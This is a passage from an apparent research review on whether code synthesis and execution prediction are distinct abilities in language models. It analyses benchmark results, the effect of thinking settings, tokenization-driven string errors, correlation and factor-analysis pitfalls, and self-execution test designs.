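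A clearer result was that, among the different versions of each program, models generally predicted outputs best for those written by their own family of models. OpenAI's models, for example, got 98.2% right on programs by OpenAI models. Most models did second best on OpenAI's programs, which suggests that those were also easier to follow. A score based on one program per problem therefore partly measures how familiar the program's style is to the model, so testers should use several programs per problem, from different writers.

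### Longer runs and states along the way

A benchmark from October 2026, *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, tests prediction of outputs and states on longer programs than CRUXEval's. It has 400 cases from 371 programs. Most cases (318) use solutions to hard LiveCodeBench contest problems, 283 in Python and 35 in C++. Another 30 use textbook algorithms, 22 use harder contest programs, and 30 run the same routine from NetworkX, a Python graph library, on different inputs.

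Each case has four conditions. In the first two, a model predicts the final output of the same code, once for an input that gives a short run and once for an input that gives a longer one. In the other two, the model sees the code with a checkpoint added and must give the values of several variables at that point in the longer run. The checkpoint is inside a loop in one condition and immediately after the loop in the other.

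In one case, a program goes through a string of 0s and 1s and keeps a running count in a variable named ans. The short input has 5 characters and the long one has 1,002. On the long input, the checkpoint inside the loop comes after 501 passes, when ans is 63250 and two other variables are both 500. After the loop, ans is 251502, which the program prints, and the other two variables are both 2.

The team tested seven settings of four models, in fresh sessions without tools. "High" and "off" are thinking settings, though for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" means the lowest setting available.

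| Setting | Short run, output | Long run, output | State inside loop | State after loop | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% | 63.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
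| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% |

These figures leave out 49 requests that got no response, 47 of them to GPT-5.6 Sol at its minimal setting. Counting those as wrong lowers that setting's total to 24.5% and changes little else.

The four models with high thinking score between 82% and 93% on short runs, but between 14.5% and 63.5% on the state after the loop. Testing only short runs would make them look nearly equal at predicting execution. The NetworkX routine is too hard to separate them, because the best setting answered 6 of 120 questions correctly and the others answered none.

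The team warns against attributing the differences between the columns to longer runs and state tracking, because several other things change at the same time. A longer input can send the run through different branches, produce larger numbers and require a longer answer. The state tasks add code for the checkpoint and require several values in a fixed format, all of which must be right. In the example above, a model that can predict the long run's output can also give the value of ans after the loop, but it still fails the state task if it gets either of the other two variables wrong.

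The team's further analysis supports the warning. For the Python contest programs and textbook algorithms, the team estimated that each doubling of the run's length raised the odds of an error by about 5%, after adjusting for the model setting, the condition, the group of programs and the amount of data in memory. The margin of error included no increase. Run length alone is therefore a poor explanation of the drop. A cleaner test, which the team proposes as future work, would change only the number of repetitions and keep the same branches and answer format.

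With thinking off, models probably guessed many of their right answers instead of tracing the code. Pairs of short and long runs of the same Python program suggest this. With high thinking, models were right on the short run and wrong on the long one in 339 of 1,372 pairs, and the reverse was true in only 26. With thinking off, the counts were 189 and 121 out of 1,025. Long runs should have been much harder for those models too if they had been tracing the code, so their guesses probably worked about as well on either input.

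### Thinking is the largest confound

Thinking matters more than any other condition in this benchmark. Turning it down lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about 50 points, DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 55 and Qwen3.8-27B's by 33. Models had to give only the exact output, so a model with thinking off had nowhere to write down intermediate values.

In contrast, Liu and colleagues found an average difference of only about 5 points between five models with thinking on or high and their counterparts with it off or low. This is probably because they told every model to execute the program step by step and showed it a worked example, so a model with thinking off could still trace the program in its answer. Turning thinking off therefore creates a different test depending on whether the prompt lets the model write out steps.

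The design of language models gives a reason to expect a large effect. Nearly all of them are transformers, which produce text one token at a time. For each token, the model passes all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, perhaps a hundred in a large model, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. If each value in a program depends on the one before it, a model that must answer at once has to compute the whole chain in one pass through the stack. More iterations of a loop make the chain longer, but the number of layers stays the same.

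Written steps remove this limit. Once the model has written an intermediate value, it can read that value from the text and continue from there on its next run through its layers. A model that writes down the total after every pass of f only has to do one addition and one comparison at a time, however long the list is.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made the argument precise in 2023. They proved that a transformer that answers at once, and whose internal numbers have limited precision, can solve only problems that a class of circuits called TC⁰ can solve. These circuits have the same number of layers however long the input is, and their number of components may grow only moderately. They almost certainly cannot track five objects through arbitrarily long series of swaps and shuffles. In further work, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can do this if it may write a number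 of steps proportional to the length of the series. If the number of steps may grow as a power of the input's length, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows in that way.

The theorem does not rule out a given model succeeding on a given program, because some chains have shortcuts. A network can combine shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, covering 128 shuffles in seven rounds. A model may also know a formula for the result. When a loop has no shortcut, a wrong answer given immediately may reflect the model's number of layers more than its grasp of the code.

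Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, tested the shuffling problem on Code World Model, which Meta trained on execution traces. Each line of the test programs reassigns five variables at once, as in a, b, c, d, e = c, a, e, b, d. The model wrote out each line and the resulting values, so the number of layers was no longer the obstacle. Its accuracy still collapsed beyond 64 lines, usually because it copied the next line of the program incorrectly, which made every later value wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model was right about 90% of the time even after 128 lines, so it could usually work out what each line does but had trouble keeping track of its position in the program.

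Turning thinking off harms synthesis less than prediction. A program like f is dozens of tokens long, and the model runs through all its layers for each token. It can also refer back to the lines it has already written. To predict [4, 0, 6], it writes only a handful of tokens and has nowhere to record intermediate totals that aren't in the answer. A model with thinking off may therefore write f correctly but fail to predict its output because writing f lets it do more computation.

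A tester should therefore run both tasks with thinking on and both with it off, and compare scores only at the same setting. Comparing thinking-off prediction scores from one source with thinking-on synthesis scores from another would show a large gap even if the two skills were identical. Both tasks should also have the same limit on how much text the model can write. With thinking off, making the answers similar in length also helps, for example by removing line 6 from f and asking for only that line.

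Published results seldom allow this comparison. The October 2026 benchmark and Liu and colleagues' study vary thinking but include no synthesis task. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) gives headline scores for Code World Model of 94.3% on CRUXEval output prediction and 68.6% on LiveCodeBench. A single score per task cannot show how much performance on that task depends on thinking, and the two benchmarks also differ greatly in difficulty.

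Comparing a "reasoning model" with an ordinary one from the same company doesn't settle the matter either, because their training differs too. In Hasanov and colleagues' study, QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained to reason at length, listed the executed lines correctly for 20.1% of the CRUXEval programs, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B did so for 34.2%.

### Errors that have little to do with semantics

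Even when a model can write out its steps, it can fail at prediction for reasons that would not hamper it in writing code. Rahmani sorted Code World Model's errors on CRUXEval, where it got 85.0% right using line-by-line traces. (Meta's figure for the same model and benchmark is 94.3%, so how a tester runs a model matters even when it can write out steps.) In 0.8% of cases, the trace ran out of space. Strings made up 73% of the other errors, but only 46% of the correct outputs. On HumanEval programs, strings made up 44% of errors and 17% of outputs.

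Rahmani's main explanation is the way models divide text into tokens. The same characters can become different tokens depending on what surrounds them. In Code World Model, the two characters "-." form one token when they stand alone. In "a-.-.b" they are separated and merged with neighboring characters, so that token never appears. When asked to split this string at each "-.", the model had to find a separator that was in the characters but not in its tokens, and it answered incorrectly.

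Rahmani tested the effect of data types separately from that of code structure by giving the model short programs made only of nested function calls, without loops or branches. With five calls, the model got all 70 programs right on seven kinds of data other than strings, including lists, sets and dictionaries. On strings, it got 75% right with two calls and only 25% with five. It got about 95% right when the same string functions were called one at a time, so if errors were independent, it would have got about 79% right with five calls.

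The comparison supports the explanation without proving it, because the string functions may also have been harder in other ways. Some of the CRUXEval errors did involve semantics, since they were about what a string method does. Rahmani also rewrote programs the model had failed on so that the trace would show more intermediate values. This raised the CRUXEval score from 85.0% to 90.4%, though a second try at only the failed programs might have raised it somewhat even without the rewriting.

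String tasks can make writing code and predicting its results look like separate skills when the gap comes from how text is split into tokens. A model can write the instruction to divide a string at "-." without locating those characters in an actual string, so it could write good string-handling code but predict its results badly. Reporting results by data type, or leaving strings out of one version of the test, would reveal this effect.

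Other errors occur when the model understands a method but makes a mistake carrying it out. In a small trial alongside the October 2026 benchmark, the team gave GPT-5.6 Sol a true rule about how the values develop in each of 12 difficult programs, which might have saved it work. Over three attempts per program, right answers rose from 24 to 26 of 36 when the model gave only the output, and stayed at 24 when it also explained itself. In some explanations, the model stated the rule correctly but then made an arithmetic mistake or miscopied a value. These are failures of performance, by the distinction in the previous section, and more help with the meaning of the code does not prevent them.

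### What changes on real-world code

CRUXEval's short functions omit most of what makes ordinary software hard to follow. Liu and colleagues collected methods from widely used Python projects, along with problems from CRUXEval, HumanEval and two other benchmarks, and rated them on nine measures of complexity, such as nesting and calls to outside libraries. No problem from the four benchmarks qualified as complex. The researchers then tested models on 250 simpler problems and 250 more complex ones.

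Average accuracy at predicting outputs fell from 72.3% on the simpler problems to 36.1% on the complex ones, and average accuracy at predicting inputs fell from 65.6% to 28.2%. On a sample of 200 problems, the models also had to predict which branches a run takes, and the share they got entirely right fell from 71.5% to 22.9%. Even Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at predicting outputs, fell from 78.4% to 44.4%.

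Part of the drop comes from the form of the answer. Real methods often take and return objects with many fields, and a prediction counts only if every field is right. On the complex problems, models got 28.2% of the inputs entirely right but 60.8% of the individual fields. Liu and colleagues' prompts also showed the structure of the expected answer, with the values left blank. Without that help, the five models with thinking set to on or high fell from 39.0% to 23.6% on complex outputs, but only from 74.5% to 72.2% on simple ones. In one case, a version of Code World Model followed the code correctly but was marked wrong because it answered with the number 0 where the method returns the text "0".

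Other errors came from misunderstanding what the code does. One method in a mathematics library returns nan ("not a number") if any of its inputs is nan. Gemini 3 Pro treated nan as an ordinary finite number, skipped the branch that returns nan, and predicted that the method would return nothing. The same misunderstanding could also lead a model to write a faulty check for nan. A tester would need code-writing tasks that depend on the same library behavior to find out, because a score on short contest problems doesn't show whether the model knows that behavior.

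## Comparing models' scores on the two tasks

The most common way to test whether writing code and predicting its behavior are one skill is to score many models on both tasks and calculate how strongly the two sets of scores correlate. This requires few resources because developers already publish many of the scores and the tester doesn't need access to the models' training. The results provide evidence about the weak-correlation claim and, if the tester uses several tests of each skill, about the two-factor claim.

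Three studies from 2024 made this kind of comparison. Most of the models they tested are now outdated, but the problems in their figures would also affect a comparison of today's models.

### Models trained on GPT's answers

Gu and colleagues plotted models' CRUXEval scores against the HumanEval scores that developers had reported. Among base models, which have had only their first round of training on large amounts of text and code, those that wrote better code also tended to predict outputs better. Gu and colleagues call this correlation weak in one part of the paper and reasonably strong in another.

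The exceptions were models fine-tuned on text generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. WizardCoder 34B began as Code Llama 34B, and fine-tuning raised its HumanEval score from 53.7% to 73.2%. On CRUXEval, it did no better than Code Llama at predicting outputs and measurably worse at predicting inputs. Phi-1, with only 1.3 billion parameters, beat most of the larger models on HumanEval but came near the bottom on CRUXEval.

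One explanation is that GPT's answers taught these models to write code without teaching them to work out what it does. Another is that the training material resembled HumanEval, so the models got better at HumanEval's problems and little else. Results for Phind 34B, a third model of this kind, favor the first explanation. Jain and colleagues tested it on contest problems published since September 2023, and it solved 21%, which was 9.5 percentage points more than the Code Llama model it came from. Its improvement at writing code therefore carried over to new problems, though part of the gain may come from following instructions better. On CRUXEval's input prediction task, Phind scored 47.9% and Code Llama 46.5%, a difference small enough to be noise.

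REval contains a similar case. Magicoder's developers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama to write better code. The two resulting versions of Magicoder averaged 41.2% and 40.9% on REval's four prediction tasks, compared with 39.4% for the original Code Llama.

### REval's correlations

Chen and colleagues tested 15 models and calculated Pearson correlations between three measures: HumanEval pass@1, average accuracy on REval's four prediction tasks, and REval's consistency score, which rewards getting the tasks right in the expected order. HumanEval pass@1 correlated at 0.772 with average accuracy and at 0.724 with consistency, while the two REval measures correlated at 0.940 with each other. The team concluded that models with similar ability to write code may differ a lot in their ability to reason about it.

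The figure of 0.940 is a poor standard for comparison because both REval measures are calculated from the same answers. A model that gets more questions right will nearly always get all four right in more sets, whatever skill the questions test.

A fairer comparison is with how well the four prediction tasks correlate with one another, which can be calculated from the paper's table of scores. The six correlations average 0.72 and range from 0.51, for outputs and next statements, to 0.88, for variable values and next statements. HumanEval's correlation with the average of the four tasks is 0.772, but its correlation with a single task would be lower, at roughly 0.69, because one task's scores are noisier than the average. The prediction tasks therefore correlate with each other barely more than with a test of writing code, which gives almost no support to the idea of two factors.

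### CodeMind's figures

*CodeMind* (Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand, 2024) tests both skills on the same code, whereas HumanEval and CRUXEval use different programs. It defines two execution tasks. Independent execution reasoning is output prediction, as in CRUXEval. Dependent execution reasoning is a form of self-execution. The model first writes a program from a description, or translates one between Java and Python. If the program passes its tests, the model then predicts what it returns for a given input.

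The team ranked the models by how often they wrote or translated code correctly and by how well they predicted the results, then compared the two rankings with Spearman's ρ, the correlation between ranks. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are n models with no ties, then ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). The paper reports 0.79 for MBPP and −0.11 for HumanEval, which would mean that on HumanEval the models that were better at writing or translating code were no better at predicting.

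These coefficients do not match the scores in the paper's table. The next table compares the reported coefficients with ones recalculated from the scores of the nine models in the paper's table. CodeNet and Avatar are the two collections of programs used for translation.

| Task | Reported ρ | Recalculated ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, MBPP | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Writing, HumanEval | −0.11 | 0.62 |
| Translating Java to Python, CodeNet | 0.54 | 0.78 |
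| Translating Python to Java, CodeNet | −0.25 | 0.42 |
| Translating Java to Python, Avatar | −0.18 | 0.45 |
| Translating Python to Java, Avatar | 0.59 | 0.79 |

All six recalculated values are positive and higher than the reported ones. With nine models and no ties, ρ can only be a multiple of 1/60, so it could be 0.78 or 0.80 but not 0.79. An early version of the paper gives different figures again, 0.85 for MBPP and 0.17 for HumanEval. The latest version drops the dependent task. The −0.11 is therefore not reliable evidence that the two skills are unrelated.

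The dependent task also has a flaw that would lower even a correctly calculated coefficient. Each model predicts outputs only for the problems it solved, so a weaker writer gets an easier test. Suppose one model solves 90 of 100 problems and another solves only the easiest 50. Both can predict the outputs of 80% of their programs for those 50 problems and 60% for harder ones. The weaker writer then scores 80% on prediction and the stronger one scores (40 + 24)/90, or 71%, although they predict equally well.

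The same selection makes another result harder to interpret. In the early version, models did 6.84% better on average on the dependent task than on the independent one. The team found that the models' own programs had at least as many branches as the benchmark's, so simpler code is an unlikely cause. But programs for the problems a model solves may be easier to predict for other reasons, such as using more familiar methods.

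A third task addresses whether models predict execution while they write code. The early version had models write programs with and without one example test in the prompt, and checked each program on that test alone. Including the test raised success by 7.36% on average. GPT-4's success rate on MBPP was 72.1% without the test, 90.7% with it, and 68.1% when the test gave a wrong output. A model could get this benefit by tracing its program on the test, but the test may also just have clarified the task. GPT-4 gained far less on HumanEval (from 88.3% to 92.0%), where the descriptions are fuller.

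CodeMind's latest version includes newer models and compares prediction with bug repair, a form of code writing in which the model must correct a faulty program. The abstract states that bug repair "is not correlated with any of the code reasoning tasks", but the scores on faulty HumanEval programs suggest that it is correlated with at least one of them.

| Model | Predicting the output | Repairing the bug |
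|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B | 29.3% | 43.3% |
| SemCoder-S 6.7B | 33.1% | 75.8% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 34.4% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 42.0% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.7% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 96.2% |
| o4-mini | 84.7% | 98.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.6% | 99.4% |

The two rankings differ only in the order of SemCoder-S and StarCoder2, which gives a ρ of 0.98. Liu and colleagues instead base their claim on how often one model succeeds at every task on the same program. CodeLlama 34B succeeded at repair and all three reasoning tasks on 5.7% of the programs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 90.4%. But if each model's successes on the four tasks were unrelated, the figures would still be about 3.5% and 88%, so most of the difference between the models comes from Claude's higher scores on the individual tasks.

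A model can repair programs whose output it predicts incorrectly, even though models that are better at prediction are nearly always better at repair. A correlation across models shows whether those that score higher on one task also score higher on the other, but not whether a model succeeds at both tasks on the same programs.

### How little nine models can establish

The uncertainty in a correlation depends mainly on the number of models, n. The usual way to estimate it is to convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of z, and converting its endpoints back gives the interval for r. This method works best for Pearson's r and gives slightly too narrow intervals for rank correlations.

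CodeMind reports a correlation of 0.79 on MBPP, which gives a z of 1.07. With nine models, the standard error of z is 1/√6, or 0.41, so the 95% interval is 0.27 to 1.87 for z and 0.26 to 0.95 for the correlation. The interval for the reported HumanEval correlation of −0.11 is −0.72 to 0.60. A true correlation of 0.5 lies inside both intervals, so even if the reported coefficients were right, they could not establish that the two skills are correlated on MBPP but not on HumanEval. The recalculated HumanEval correlation of 0.62 has an interval of −0.08 to 0.91, which ranges from no relationship to a very close one.

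REval tested 15 models, which gives its correlation of 0.772 a somewhat narrower confidence interval, from 0.43 to 0.92. With 50 models, a correlation of 0.8 would have an interval of 0.67 to 0.88, which is narrow enough to be useful.

These calculations assume the models are unrelated. Seven of REval's 15 models are versions of Code Llama or were fine-tuned from it, and closely related models add less information than unrelated ones, so the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate.

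### General quality, noise and leaked tests

Even a precise correlation can be misleading. One cause is general model quality, which raises both scores at once. Take three small models and three large ones:

| Model | Synthesis | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Small A | 20% | 30% |
| Small B | 25% | 25% |
| Small C | 30% | 20% |
| Large A | 70% | 80% |
| Large B | 75% | 75% |
| Large C | 80% | 70% |

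Among models of the same size, a model that scores higher on writing code always scores lower on predicting what code does, and the correlation between the two scores is −1. Across all six models, the correlation is 0.95, because the large models score higher on both tasks.

A single strong model can have the same effect. In REval's scores, line coverage and output prediction correlate at 0.58 across all 15 models. Removing GPT-4-Turbo, which was the best at both, lowers that correlation to 0.01 and the average correlation among the four prediction tasks from 0.72 to 0.44. A tester should therefore plot the scores before trusting the coefficient, and recalculate it without the models at the extremes.

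Noise has the opposite effect, because it makes the tests less reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences among models, so it depends on the spread of the models as much as on the length of the test. Gu and colleagues estimate that the choice of problems adds about 1.5 percentage points of noise to a CRUXEval score, and that randomness in the model's answers adds 0.2 points. This hardly matters if the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. But if a tester compares only the best models, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, reliability is 2² / (2² + 1.5²), or 0.64.

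HumanEval is less reliable because it has only 164 problems. For a model that solves 90%, the noise from the choice of problems is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 164), or 2.3 points, and the same calculation gives a reliability of 0.42. Even if both benchmarks measured exactly the same skill, these models' scores would correlate at only √(0.64 × 0.42), or 0.52. This is a worst case because all the models answer the same problems, so an unusually hard set lowers all their scores together and doesn't change the correlation.

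Including models of every size raises the correlation between the two scores, because models that are better in general do better on both tasks. A tester can limit this effect by comparing only similar models, but then noise lowers the correlation. Longer and harder tests, on which good models still differ, reduce the effect of noise.

Contamination, meaning that a model has seen test items in training, can hide a correlation if it affects one benchmark and only some of the models. Suppose five models score 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% on prediction, and each gets the same score on synthesis, so the correlation is 1. If the weakest model has memorized many of the synthesis problems and scores 80% on them instead, the correlation across the five models drops to 0. A tester who overlooked the contamination would wrongly conclude that writing and predicting are unrelated.

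Something similar happened with HumanEval. Jain and colleagues compared models' scores on HumanEval+, a version with more thorough tests, with their scores on the team's own set of easy contest problems. Base models and the large companies' closed models scored about the same on both, but many fine-tuned open models did much better on HumanEval+. DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the contest problems. The team suspects that such models are overfitted to HumanEval, which could mean that they trained on its problems or mostly on similar exercises. Across all the models, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.72, although both benchmarks test how well models write code.

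Contamination of both benchmarks can raise the correlation between scores. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter model did far worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, a date just before the model's release, and the drop appeared in both code synthesis and execution prediction. If a study mixes models that were trained on the older problems with models that were not, the exposure raises both scores for the first group and makes the two skills look more alike.

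### Removing general ability

One way to deal with general quality is a partial correlation, which removes from both scores whatever a third score can predict. If x is synthesis, y is prediction and g is a measure of general ability, the partial correlation is

(r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²)).

Suppose synthesis and prediction correlate at 0.77, and each correlates at 0.85 with a test of general knowledge. Their partial correlation, controlling for the knowledge test, is (0.77 − 0.7225)/0.2775, or 0.17, so nearly all of the agreement came from general ability. If each correlates with the knowledge test at only 0.70, the partial correlation is 0.55, which suggests that the two coding tasks share something beyond general ability.

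The result depends heavily on the third test. If that test is noisy, it won't fully control for general ability. A math test may control for too much, because working through a calculation is part of what execution prediction measures.

Factor analysis avoids relying on one such test by estimating the general ability from all the scores. In the simplest model, each test score depends on one underlying ability, to a degree called the test's loading, and on something unique to that test. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings. If two synthesis tests each have a loading of 0.9 and two prediction tests each have a loading of 0.8, the synthesis tests correlate with each other at 0.81, the prediction tests with each other at 0.64, and a synthesis test with a prediction test at 0.72. The synthesis tests correlate more with each other than with the prediction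 tests, even though all four depend on the same underlying ability.

If a single ability explains the correlations, a rule follows from those products. The correlation between the two synthesis tests times the correlation between the two prediction tests must equal the product of two correlations that each pair a synthesis test with a prediction test, with each test used once. Here both products are 0.52 (0.81 × 0.64 and 0.72 × 0.72). If the correlations between skills were 0.50 instead, the second product would be 0.25, and at least one more factor would be needed.

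LiveCodeBench tests models on four tasks: code generation, self-repair (fixing their own faulty programs), code execution, and test output prediction. Jain and colleagues tested 34 instruction-tuned models, using 511 problems for generation and 479 execution cases drawn from people's correct solutions to 85 problems. To limit contamination, they counted only problems released since September 2023. The correlation between models' scores was 0.98 for generation and repair, 0.96 for execution and test output prediction, and 0.89 for generation and execution. All the other pairs were above 0.88.

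One ability cannot produce these figures exactly, because it would make the product of the two within-pair correlations equal the product of two correlations across the pairs. The within-pair product is 0.98 × 0.96, or 0.94. The cross-pair product includes the 0.89 between generation and execution, so it cannot exceed 0.89. Sampling error could account for some of the gap, but as they stand the figures point to a second factor that separates writing tasks from tasks that ask for a value.

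That second factor could reflect careful calculation or better use of written steps, rather than an understanding of how programs run. Models' scores on test output prediction, which involves no reading of code, correlate almost perfectly with their scores on execution. Both tasks require working out one exact value, and Jain and colleagues note that Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large did especially well on them when the models could write out their reasoning. The link between generation and repair is partly a result of the test's design, because each model repairs the programs it wrote for the generation task.

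The second factor is also small. Generation and execution scores in LiveCodeBench correlate at 0.89, compared with 0.72 for the two synthesis benchmarks in the team's other comparison, so among these models, changing the benchmark lowered the correlation more than changing the skill did.

Factor analyses of larger sets of benchmarks usually find one dominant ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two early analyses. Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models, including one for reasoning. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing nearly redundant ones. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, which they attributed to a general factor. More recently, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten standard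 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

None of these analyses appears to include a test of execution prediction, so they cannot show whether it forms a separate factor. They do give a reason to expect high correlations between almost any two benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analyzes 19 models on a core set of five tests, of which only HumanEval measures coding. The paper reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, and concludes that the two abilities are nearly independent. But it calculated such correlations from as few as five models. With five, the 95% confidence interval around 0.04 would run from about −0.87 to 0.89.

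Adding execution prediction to a battery of tests would not be enough by itself to show whether it and writing code are separate skills. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors, most of which grouped tasks by answer format, such as classification or free text. Synthesis tests require a program and output prediction requires a value, so a factor analysis could separate them on format alone. The same study found that tasks most models had already mastered merged into the general factor, while harder tasks formed their own factors. The best models now solve nearly all of HumanEval, so it could also merge into the general factor and look less like a separate skill than a harder synthesis test would.

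Scores on different kinds of code writing can also correlate weakly. *DevBench* (2026) tested nine models in six programming languages on several categories of code generation. The rank correlation was 0.74 between continuing a pattern in existing code and writing code that fits the purpose of the surrounding code, but only 0.17 between continuing a pattern and using a library correctly. According to the paper, these figures are not a formal factor model, and the 54 data points come from only nine models. Still, if two kinds of writing can correlate this weakly, a correlation of 0.17 between writing code and predicting what it does would be weak evidence that they are separate skills.

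## Testing a model on the code it wrote

HumanEval and CRUXEval use different programs, so a gap between a model's scores on them may reflect the programs as well as the model's skills. Self-execution avoids this problem by having a model write a program and then predict what that same program returns. The model chose every operation in the program, so a wrong prediction is unlikely to come from an unfamiliar library or an odd style. If the program passes its tests and the model still mispredicts its output, the model appears to have one skill without the other. Self-execution therefore seems to be the most direct test of whether writing code and predicting what it does are separate skills. The dependent execution task in Liu and colleagues' CodeMind was an early version of it.

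### The four outcomes

A tester can run it in five steps:

1. Give the model a description and have it write a program.
2. Run the program on a set of tests. Record whether it passes and what it returns for each input.
3. In a new session, show the model its program without the description or comments, and with the function renamed f. Ask what it returns for one of the inputs.
4. Compare the answer with what the program actually returned, even if the program is wrong.
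5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with programs that other models wrote for the same problem.

The new session matters because a model may work through an example while writing the program, and could then copy the result. Step 5 checks whether a model's own code is easier for it than other code. Each problem ends up in one of four cells:

| | Predicted the output correctly | Predicted the output wrongly |
|---|---|---|
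| **Wrote a correct program** | Fits one skill, though the model may have relied on what the program is for | Fits two skills, though a slip in the calculation would look the same |
| **Wrote a wrong program** | Probably followed the code, including the mistake | Could not follow the code, or expected it to work as intended |

The running-total function from the first section resets its total when the total goes above 10. If a model writes "total >= 10" in line 6 instead of "total > 10", the program returns [0, 1] for the input [10, 1], but the description requires [10, 0]. A model that follows the code will predict [0, 1], and one that goes by the function's purpose will predict [10, 0]. For the input [4, 9, 6], both will predict [4, 0, 6], because the correct and the faulty program both return it. If the program is correct, the two models will give the same answer for every input.

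A tester needs all four cells, because a single row can show a gap between the skills where none exists. Suppose a model writes 80 of 100 programs correctly, predicts the outputs of 80 correctly, and does both for 70, so it is equally good at the two tasks. If the tester keeps only the 80 programs the model wrote correctly, it scores 100% on writing and 87.5% (70 of 80) on predicting. If the tester instead keeps only the 80 programs whose outputs the model predicted correctly, the two scores are reversed.

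### ReMind's gap between writing and predicting

In *ReMind*, Gao, Peng and Ren (2025) studied only the top row. They tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1. They ran o1 at low and high thinking effort and counted it as two models. All five models wrote programs for problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. The researchers kept the problems that every model solved, 152 from HumanEval and 328 from LiveCodeBench, and had each model reason step by step about what the programs return.

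The next table gives the share of problems where a model predicted every tested output correctly. "Others' code" is the average over programs from the other four models. For "rewritten", the model first rewrote those programs and then predicted their outputs.

| Model | HumanEval, own code | Others' code | Others', rewritten | LiveCodeBench, own code | Others' code | Others', rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
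| GPT-4o-mini | 55.3% | 51.6% | 53.6% | 42.1% | 38.1% | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.5% | 52.6% | 57.9% | 48.8% | 40.0% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% | 82.3% | 86.5% | 57.3% | 53.4% | 55.2% |
| o1, low | 96.1% | 83.6% | 86.5% | 61.6% | 54.3% | 56.0% |
| o1, high | 97.4% | 82.9% | 86.5% | 64.0% | 57.9% | 59.8% |

Every model had written correct programs for all these problems, but none predicted all the outputs of its own programs. Gao and colleagues call the shortfall from 100% an "intrinsic reasoning gap". It was largest for GPT-4o-mini, which scored 55.3%, a gap of 44.7 percentage points.

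The 100% is a result of the filter. If the team had asked GPT-4o-mini to solve the same 152 problems again, it would probably have failed some, because a model that solves a problem once doesn't always solve it again. A fair comparison would use new attempts at writing the code, or keep all the problems and report the whole two-by-two table. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* doesn't use this filter. Before any extra training on output prediction, Code World Model correctly predicted 57.7% and 68.6% of the outputs of its own solutions on two sets of contest problems.

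The 55.3% comes from a strict marking rule, under which one wrong output makes the whole problem count as wrong. Problems have an average of 6.9 tests in the HumanEval set and 14.6 in the LiveCodeBench set. In synthesis, the program also has to pass every test, but the computer does the calculating, so the model has no more work to do once it has written a correct program. To predict every output correctly, the model has to carry out about seven separate calculations without a mistake for a typical HumanEval problem, and nearly fifteen for a LiveCodeBench one.

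If a model gets each output right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all m of a problem's tests right with probability A = p^m. Its accuracy per output is therefore p = A^(1/m). For GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval, that is 0.553^(1/6.9), or about 92%.

| Model | HumanEval, whole problems | HumanEval, per output | LiveCodeBench, whole problems | LiveCodeBench, per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
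| GPT-4o-mini | 55.3% | 91.8% | 42.1% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.5% | 97.8% | 48.8% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% | 98.8% | 57.3% | 96.3% |
| o1, low | 96.1% | 99.4% | 61.6% | 96.7% |
| o1, high | 97.4% | 99.6% | 64.0% | 97.0% |

These estimates are optimistic because they assume that errors are independent. A model that misreads one line of a program may get several outputs wrong for the same reason, and some programs are harder than others. Assuming 6.9 tests for every HumanEval problem, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy per output must be between 55.3%, if it got every output wrong on each problem it failed, and 93.5%, if it got only one wrong on each. The estimate of 91.8% is close to the upper end. For o1 at high effort on LiveCodeBench, the range is 64.0% to 97.5%.

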